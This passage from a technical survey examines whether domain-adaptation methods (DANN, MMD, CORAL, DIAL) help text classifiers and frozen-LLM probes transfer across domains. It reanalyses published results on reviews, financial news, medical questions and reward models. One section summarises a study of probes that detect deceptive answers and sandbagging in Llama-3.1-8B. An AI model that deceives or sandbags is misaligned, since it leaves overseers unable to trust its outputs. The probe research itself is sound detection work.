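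A domain classifier could still learn to separate the pools by memorising individual reviewers' habits, since all of a reviewer's texts are in the same pool. Removing traces of those habits might make a model more consistent across reviewers, but it could not teach the model how an unfamiliar reviewer assigns stars.

Reviewers differ in the star ratings they give for similar opinions, a concept shift that feature alignment cannot correct. The 2020 model scored 74.7% on new reviews by people in its training data and 71.9% on reviews by other people. One reviewer in the training data gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", where another might have given three.

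Amazon-WILDS is therefore a fair test of whether alignment is a safe default for a classifier that will be applied to reviews from new users, and on this evidence it brings no benefit. The result is weak evidence about adapting from book reviews to kitchen appliance reviews. The 2021 paper similarly notes that its text datasets measure performance on subpopulations and do not require adaptation to a completely distinct domain.

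Koh and colleagues also tested shifts between product categories, but left them out of the benchmark because the loss of accuracy was not consistently large. They trained BERT on up to a million reviews from four categories (books, films and TV, home and kitchen, and electronics) and tested it on 23 others. On clothing, its accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. The gap was smaller on pet supplies (76.8% compared with 78.8%) and small or absent on most other categories. Some of the category-specific models had far less training data, so the true gaps may be larger.

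In the same experiment, training on more varied labelled text helped more reliably than alignment has. Koh and colleagues compared the four-category model with one trained on the same number of reviews, all from books. The four-category model was more accurate on 20 of the 23 unseen categories, with an average gain of 1.5 points over all 23. This gain is about as large as the better gains from adaptation on the twelve-pair benchmark, and it required no target text.

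### Choosing settings without target labels

WILDS supplies a labelled validation domain for tuning. By contrast, someone adapting a classifier from book reviews to kitchen reviews often has only labelled book reviews and unlabelled kitchen reviews, but still has to choose λ, the learning rates and a stopping point. They can't choose these by target accuracy, because measuring it requires target labels.

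Researchers have often used those labels anyway. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers on image classification from leading conferences. Of the 35 papers with published code, 33 used target labels in some form to choose models. Six papers reported using a method that needs no target labels, but the code for five of them did use them.

The simplest substitute is the error on source texts kept out of training. It can rank models wrongly because it gives most weight to texts that are common in the source. Suppose that every review is about either plot or durability. Plot reviews make up 90% of the source and 20% of the target:

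| | Error on plot reviews | Error on durability reviews | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 16.8% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 9.2% |

Model A looks better on the source but makes nearly twice as many errors on the target.

Importance-weighted validation corrects this by applying the covariate-shift weights, w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), to the validation errors. The estimate of the target error is

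(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where g is the model and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. On average over source texts, the p_S in the denominator cancels the probability of drawing the text, which leaves the target error. In the example, plot reviews get a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and durability reviews a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted errors are then 16.8% and 9.2%, as they should be.

The method's weakness is variance. With 400 source reviews for validation, only about 40 concern durability, and each mistake on one of them adds 8/400, or 2 points, to the estimated error. Model B would make about 4 such mistakes, give or take 2, so its estimate could easily be off by 4 points. Like any reweighting, the method also fails when the domains barely overlap.

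You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed deep embedded validation, or DEV, to reduce this variance. DEV computes the weights from the model's features instead of from the texts, because alignment has already brought the two sets of features closer together. A small classifier learns to tell the domains apart, and its output gives the weight of a source text with feature vector z:

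w(z) = (n_S / n_T) × P(target | z) / P(source | z).

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target texts. If they are equal and the classifier gives a source text an 80% probability of being a target text, that text's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

DEV then uses the fact that correct weights average 1. If the 400 validation reviews happen to include 48 about durability instead of 40, the average weight is 1.16, and the estimated error of Model B rises to about 10.8%. DEV measures how strongly the weighted errors rise with the weights and subtracts the part that the excess of 0.16 explains. Here the correction is 1.6 points, which returns the estimate to 9.2%.

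In the experiments of You and colleagues, models chosen by DEV were nearly as accurate as models chosen with target labels. But computing weights from features also assumes that texts with the same feature vector have the same label in both domains. Under perfect alignment every weight is 1, so DEV reduces to the source validation error. DEV therefore cannot detect the class swap from the theory section, one of the main ways alignment fails, because the source validation error is zero although every target prediction is wrong.

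It also becomes numerically unstable in that situation. Musgrave and colleagues point out that the correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become enormous or undefined when the weights hardly vary.

Soft neighbourhood density, a 2021 method, uses only the target texts. It computes the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of every pair of target texts and converts each text's similarities into a probability distribution. The score is the average entropy of these distributions, which is high when each text has many close neighbours. The idea is that good features form dense clusters, one for each class.

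A collapsed model, which maps all the texts to one point, gets an even better score although its features no longer carry any information. With 1,000 target texts in two tight clusters of 500, each text has about 500 equally close neighbours, so the entropy is ln 500, or 6.2. If the model collapses, the entropy rises to ln 1,000, or 6.9.

Musgrave and colleagues also tested an information-maximisation score, which is the entropy of the model's average prediction minus the average entropy of its individual predictions. The score is highest when the model is confident about each text and predicts all classes equally often, so it favours the wrong model under label shift. If 80% of target reviews are positive, a fully confident classifier scores 0.50 if it labels every review correctly and 0.69 if it labels half of them positive.

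### How much of the gain survives

Musgrave and colleagues tested adaptation algorithms from 20 papers on 19 image transfer tasks. The tasks came from digits and from two collections of object images, Office31 and OfficeHome. For each algorithm and task, they tried 100 random settings for each of two feature layers. They then trained four more models with the best settings and averaged the five runs. In the first part of the study they chose settings with target labels, so the following averages are upper limits on what a user without such labels could expect:

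| Method | Office31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| ADDA | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| CORAL | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| MMD | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| DANN | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Best algorithm tested | 88.7% | 69.8% |

Alignment did help on these images when target labels guided the settings. DANN gained 5.4 and 3.1 points, and CORAL gained 1.9 and 0.6. Published gains had been much larger. In papers from 2021, the best method's largest average lead over plain fine-tuning on any one task was 26.5 points on Office31 and 32.5 on OfficeHome. In the re-run, the largest leads were 16.4 and 12.7 points, about three fifths and two fifths of the reported ones. The leads over DANN fell from 15.7 and 20.3 points to 5.6 and 7.9, which suggests that earlier papers had compared new methods with a poorly tuned DANN.

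The second part of the study repeated the search on 11 of the tasks and chose settings without target labels. Musgrave and colleagues first discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of plain fine-tuning's, because a low source accuracy went with a low target accuracy. (The reverse did not hold, as many models were accurate on the source and poor on the target.) The table compares the average gain on those 11 tasks when target labels guide the settings with the average accuracy lost by using each substitute:

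| Method | Gain with target labels | Loss with information maximisation | Loss with DEV | Loss with soft neighbourhood density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 7.7 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| MMD | 4.5 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| CORAL | 2.4 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 13.8 |

The loss exceeds the gain in eight of the nine combinations. DANN with DEV is the exception, and much of DANN's average gain comes from the only digit task, where it gained 36 points. Subtracting one column from another gives only a rough comparison, because the gains and losses come from separate runs and the losses are measured against the best accuracy found in the search, which is a generous reference point.

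The substitutes did even worse when they were also used to choose the algorithm. The model that DEV picked beat plain fine-tuning on only three of the 11 tasks, based on the plain scores from the first part of the study. Soft neighbourhood density picked a model at chance level on all 11, even after the filter on source accuracy, as expected given that it favours a single cluster.

Image results do not transfer exactly to text. But on sentiment tasks, alignment usually gains less than two points, even in the papers that introduced the methods, so a selection error much smaller than those in the table would cancel the gain.

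Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion about domain generalisation with DomainBed, their collection of seven image datasets with shared training code. They argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and compared rules that use held-out data from the training domains, leave out one training domain at a time, or use labelled data from the test domain. Carefully implemented plain training was as accurate overall as the specialised methods. Later image results for CORAL are similar. It scored 67.0 in a 2025 comparison, against 68.1 for plain training.

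A user who can find some labels can avoid these substitutes. One option is to tune on a labelled third domain, as WILDS does. For example, someone adapting from book reviews to kitchen appliance reviews could tune on DVD reviews. This works only if the shift to the third domain resembles the shift to the target, and it uses up labelled text that could have made the training data more varied.

The other option is to label a small sample of the target data. Musgrave and colleagues object that these labels would be better used for training, and that the problem is then no longer unsupervised. With 200 labelled texts and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 2.1 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a DANN run that has collapsed, but too small to choose between two values of λ whose accuracies differ by half a point.

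## Alignment on top of frozen modern models

Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters takes far more compute than fine-tuning BERT, so many researchers freeze the large model and train only a small classifier on its stored feature vectors. When that classifier is a single linear layer, they usually call it a probe. DANN, MMD and CORAL fit this design because they all work on feature vectors, and repeating a run with other settings or another seed takes little compute.

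Freezing also rules out the usual form of target-domain pretraining, which did better than alignment in most of the BERT experiments but changes the model's weights. Rawhani and colleagues instead froze BERT and trained added modules to predict masked words. A different module design scored almost the same with this training (76.28 against 76.39), so the design seems to matter little. But every training step still runs the whole model, so this method loses the computation saved by using stored vectors.

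### From reviews to films and financial news

Tran and colleagues tested alignment on five frozen models. Three are versions of Qwen3-Embedding, a family of models that turn texts into vectors, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The others are RoBERTa-base and FinBERT, a BERT model further pretrained on financial text. They trained an adapter, here a small network with about 6 million parameters, on top of each model, using about 72,000 labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews. The targets were the 872 film-review sentences and 93 financial-news sentences mentioned earlier.

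On four of the models they compared plain training with DANN, MMD and a contrastive loss, alone and combined. The contrastive loss pulls source texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart. It does not compare domains and needs no target text. The macro F1 scores on film reviews were:

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
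| Source labels only | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| DANN | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.919 | 0.848 |
| MMD | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.881 | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.850 |
| All three | 0.875 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.828 |

Alignment with DANN, MMD or both did not help, changing the score by between −0.020 and +0.003. Tran and colleagues write that the six scores for each model lie within 0.006 of each other and that plain training is always best or tied for best, but their table contradicts both claims. The scores span a range of 0.020 for the 4B model and 0.028 for FinBERT, and MMD narrowly beat plain training on the 0.6B and 8B models. Overall, the table is slightly less favorable to alignment than their description. With alignment, the 4B model got up to 17 fewer of 872 sentences right.

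On financial news the scores varied much more:

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

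DANN and MMD together raised the 0.6B model's score from 0.309 to 0.637, the largest gain from alignment in any text experiment described so far. DANN alone lowered FinBERT's score from 0.902 to 0.796. Both results need checking against the size and make-up of the test set.

Of the 93 financial sentences, 57 are positive and 36 negative. Calling every sentence negative would score 0.28, calling every sentence positive would score 0.38, and guessing at random would score about 0.49. The 0.6B model without alignment scored 0.309, so it either gave almost every sentence the same label or got most of them wrong. A score of 0.637 is better but still weak. In a separate run with all three penalties, the 0.6B model classified 65 sentences correctly, compared with 57 for always answering "positive".

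The features may still be useful despite the near-collapse. If nearly all the financial vectors lie on the negative side of the boundary learned from reviews, the classifier may still give good news higher scores than bad news. Matching the means of the two domains would then move the vectors back across the boundary and could produce a gain of this size. Moving the decision threshold until about half of the sentences are classified as positive might produce a similar gain without any training. An AUROC would measure whether the ranking was already sound, but Tran and colleagues report only F1 and accuracy.

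The contrastive loss alone raised the 0.6B model's score to 0.549, well above DANN or MMD alone. A loss that doesn't align the domains therefore produced about three quarters of the main reported gain.

Chance could also account for much of the pattern. With 93 sentences, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 5 points. Only the 8B model's scores are averaged over three seeds, and their standard deviations reach 0.118, more than the drop that DANN caused in FinBERT. On the 4B model, DANN and MMD together did worse than either alone, the reverse of the 0.6B result. Because these are single runs, the reversal could reflect either model size or luck.

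The order of training mattered more than any penalty. In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues adapted each classifier to film reviews first and to financial news second, using all three penalties throughout. The table compares this with the same penalties applied to financial news from scratch:

| Model | Financial news from scratch | Film reviews first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.537 | 0.689 |
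| Qwen3 4B | 0.689 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.428 | 0.944 |
| FinBERT | 0.763 | 0.731 |

The 8B model gained 0.516 from the film stage. This stage may have helped by teaching the adapter to handle short texts, since the film sentences average 20 words and the financial sentences 24, while the Yelp and Amazon reviews average 128 and 76. Tran and colleagues did not run the film-first order without alignment penalties, so it's unclear how much the penalties contributed to the 0.944.

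FinBERT's drop in score under DANN fits a mechanism from the theory section. Gradient reversal trains the adapter to drop whatever distinguishes financial text from reviews, and Tran and colleagues argue that this includes the financial knowledge that makes FinBERT useful. But MMD also makes the two domains more alike, and it raised FinBERT's score by 0.021, or about two of the 93 test sentences. The explanation can hold only if the adversary removes more than MMD does, which no one measured. The baseline of 0.902 is also in doubt, because the best-known release of FinBERT was fine-tuned on labelled sentences from Financial PhraseBank, the source of the test sentences. If Tran and colleagues used that version, the frozen model had already learned from target labels.

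### Does alignment help where the model lacks coverage?

Tran and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that alignment helps when the frozen model's pretraining did not cover the target domain, as with the 0.6B model and financial news. They think it is useless or harmful when pretraining did cover the domain, as with film reviews or with FinBERT. They offer this as a guideline that needs larger tests. It also fits some older evidence, such as Ryu and Lee's larger gains on distant domains and the lack of any gain on Amazon-WILDS.

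If a model knew nothing about financial language, its vectors would not separate good financial news from bad, and no penalty on those vectors could add the distinction. Aligning frozen features can help only when the vectors already contain that information and the classifier trained on reviews fails to use it. Training the same adapter on labelled financial news would test whether the information is present, but Tran and colleagues report no such score.

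Their only measure of coverage is the score without alignment, which makes the pattern hard to interpret. A model with a low score has more room to improve, and a low score in a single run may be partly bad luck that would disappear in the next run. Both effects would produce large gains for weak baselines and small ones for strong baselines, whatever the pretraining data contained.

The 8B model doesn't fit the rule well either. When training started from scratch, it scored 0.421 on financial news, and no combination of penalties raised the score above 0.428. Yet the same frozen vectors gave a score of 0.944 after the film stage, so they contained the information the classifier needed. The adapters of Malik and colleagues are another counterexample, because MMD helped little on telephone conversations, which BERT's pretraining hardly covered.

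Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to recognise deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios. Without any alignment penalty, these probes reached an AUROC of only 0.706 on reports of insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on target labels scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on the three test sets, even though they used only the 100 directions in which the role-playing features varied most. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the probe trained on role-playing had learned the wrong direction.

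Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-playing probe to between 8 and 15 of those 100 directions, which they chose using target labels. AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, although the probe's weights still came from role-playing data alone. These scores are an upper bound, because a user without target labels can't choose the directions this way. They also asked a language model to judge, from source examples only, which directions looked general enough to transfer. The 19 directions it rated highest gave 0.881 on insider trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

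These gains came from removing directions that a source classifier relies on too much, without trying to match the domains. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source dataset, and did not run CORAL or DANN on the same features. A study of Google's Gemma-3 did include CORAL, and also measured how much a probe gains just from having fewer features.

### Predicting Gemma-3's wrong answers

A probe that predicts when a language model is about to answer wrongly could be used to send difficult questions to a person, but such probes often lose accuracy on new data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes that separate true from false statements in medical question answering. The probes mostly kept their performance when the style or medical specialty changed, but their AUROC fell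 by 0.12 to 0.21 on questions from another collection.

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained logistic regression to predict whether the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 would answer a question wrongly. The input was the model's hidden state at one layer, a vector of 2,560 numbers, recorded after it had read the question and before it wrote any of the answer. Their domains were nine collections of medical questions, from patient forums to licensing exams, and five collections of reading-comprehension questions. They held out one collection at a time and trained on the others of the same type. Another language model graded the medical answers against reference answers.

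For CORAL they set aside 97 to 99 unlabelled prompts from each held-out collection and tested on other prompts. This is a cleaner design than the transductive one of Tran and colleagues. They applied closed-form CORAL to 250 of the 2,560 features, chosen from source data in one of two ways. The first, pooled selection, ranks features by how strongly they separate right from wrong answers in all source data together. The second, stable selection, favours features whose strength varies little between collections. Average AUROC over the held-out collections was:

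| Probe | Target data used | Medical questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,560 features | none | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| 250 random features | none | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| 250 features, pooled selection | none | 0.657 | 0.807 |
| The same with CORAL | unlabelled prompts | 0.691 | 0.793 |
| 250 features, stable selection | none | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| The same with CORAL | unlabelled prompts | 0.697 | 0.768 |
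| All features, trained on the target | labels | 0.637 | 0.759 |

CORAL raised the pooled probe's AUROC by 0.034 on medical questions (95% interval 0.007 to 0.063) and lowered it by 0.014 on reading comprehension (95% interval −0.029 to just above zero). With stable selection, the medical gain was only 0.008 and could easily be due to chance.

About nine tenths of the medical gain came from one collection, MedRedQA, which consists of questions from a patient forum. The AUROC there rose from 0.539 to 0.819. Gemma-3 answered only 8 of the 130 test questions wrongly, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.125, and the rise equals little more than two such moves. Over the other eight collections, CORAL's average gain was 0.004. Five improved and three got worse, and the largest loss, 0.081, was on AfriMed-QA, a collection of African clinical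 questions.

The results are less favourable on average precision. For each true error, this measure computes the share of errors among the items ranked at least as high, then averages those shares. It depends mostly on the top of the list, which matters when a person can check only a few answers. CORAL lowered average precision from 0.440 to 0.427 on medical questions and from 0.698 to 0.498 on AfriMed-QA.

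The random features are the most informative control. Jafar and colleagues drew ten random sets of 250 features and averaged the results. The average beat the probe on all 2,560 features in both kinds of question answering, and on medical questions it also beat pooled selection without CORAL. CORAL beat the random features by 0.013. On MedRedQA, random features raised the AUROC from 0.539 to 0.651. The full probe evidently had too many features for its roughly 2,600 training examples, so almost any restriction helped.

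CORAL may have worked partly as another such restriction. A covariance matrix estimated from 97 prompts shows variation in at most 96 of the 250 directions. Matching the source features to that covariance shrinks them in the other 154, so a probe with a penalty on large weights relies on those directions less. Jafar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an exploratory run is consistent with it. With a weak penalty on the probe's weights, CORAL raised the medical AUROC on all features from 0.576 to 0.613. A stronger penalty, chosen on source data, gave 0.627 without any target text.

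Alignment also had little room to improve scores. A probe trained on labels from the target collection scored about the same as one trained on the other collections (0.637 against 0.627 on medical questions). The target-trained probe had far fewer examples, so its score is a low ceiling, but a user with a few hundred labels would face the same one. Adding only 50 target labels to the source data improved the full-feature probe from 0.619 to 0.641, which was still below the random features.

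Jafar and colleagues also tested transfer between medical question answering and reading comprehension. Probes trained on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.50 on reading comprehension, and probes trained on reading comprehension had 0.49 on medical questions, both about chance. CORAL lowered these scores to 0.46 and 0.48. Models probably give wrong answers for different reasons when recalling a medical fact than when finding a phrase in a passage. This would be a concept shift, which CORAL cannot correct.

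In an appendix, Jafar and colleagues tested whether the MMD between source and target predicted how much AUROC a transferred probe lost relative to one trained on the target. Across the nine medical collections, the correlation was 0.25 (p = 0.52), though nine points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The study did not use MMD as a training penalty.

A related weakness is how people tune probes. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between language models instead of between domains, using 600 unlabelled sentences to map one model's features onto another's. Flexible maps fitted those sentences better than a plain rotation, but the probes then worked worse because the maps shrank some directions much more than others, distorting the ones the probe needed. The simplest probe, which uses only the difference between the two class means, transferred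 best. On a test of unsafe prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression tuned on the source model. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that good source accuracy and a close match on unlabelled text are both poor predictors of transfer.

### Other tests on large-model features

Few researchers have tested feature alignment on large language models. Of the studies described here, only those by Tran and colleagues and by Jafar and colleagues apply DANN, MMD or CORAL to text features from a frozen model of the 2020s and compare the result with plain training. The other recent tests use an older encoder, change the large model during training or work with images.

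Kowalski and Piotrowska (2026), in *Cross-Platform Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal MOOC Learner Satisfaction Prediction*, froze RoBERTa-base and predicted the star ratings of online courses from reviews and activity logs. They trained on two unnamed platforms and tested on a third. DANN reduced the root-mean-square error, a typical distance in stars between prediction and rating, from 0.76 to 0.70. Correcting for the third platform's more generous ratings reduced it to 0.66.

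These errors are large for the data. Ratings on the third platform average 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so predicting 4.70 for every course review would give an error of about 0.55. This constant guess needs no extra information, because the correction already uses the platform's average rating. DANN improved a poor predictor here, so the result is little evidence of whether it would improve a good one.

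*TruthPrInt* (2025) describes a detector for objects that image-captioning models invent. The method projects the models' hidden states into a space where the source and target domains look alike, which helps the detector transfer between them. One of the paper's tests changes both the images and the captioning model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a change of domain.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, report the best results for adversarial alignment on a larger model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B to predict which of two answers people prefer. They did this by training small added matrices, so the model's features were not frozen. Their method, DIAL, replaces DANN's domain classifier with a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source vectors must move to match the target vectors. This distance gives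 a useful gradient even when the domains do not overlap, a case in which DANN's reversed gradient vanishes.

The table gives averages over each group of tests. The first three rows are accuracies, and the last is a correlation with human scores. The second column of scores comes from training that also includes next-word prediction on target text, the equivalent of UDALM for this kind of model.

| Source and target | Source labels only | With next-word prediction | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
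|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites to original posts | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to full essays | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

On translated posts, DIAL did as well as training on target labels, and it beat source-only training in eight of the nine combinations of language and topic. Next-word prediction did not help there, contrary to the usual result on BERT. For noisy posts, Wu and Choudhury suggest that it did not help because the model's pretraining data already included plenty of internet text. They were testing their own method, with three seeds and test sets of about 1,000 examples in most settings.

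The first two shifts suit alignment unusually well. The target posts are either machine translations of the same kind of posts or the originals of formal rewrites, so the domains differ mainly in language or style, as with the synthetic medical notes that Deep CORAL handled well. Each pair also has one preferred and one rejected answer, so the classes are balanced. In the ten-example test, the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same dataset, so the domain doesn't really change. In the essay test, where the content changes too, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap to training on target labels and barely beat next-word prediction.

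Wu and Choudhury also describe how a version of the class swap could make DIAL fail. Suppose the source task is to pick the vegetable out of several fruits, and the target task is to pick the fruit out of several vegetables. The model could match source fruits with target fruits and learn to prefer anything that is not a fruit, which is always right on the source task and always wrong on the target task. They recommend more varied target data, so that the model has to represent "the odd one out" instead of a particular food.
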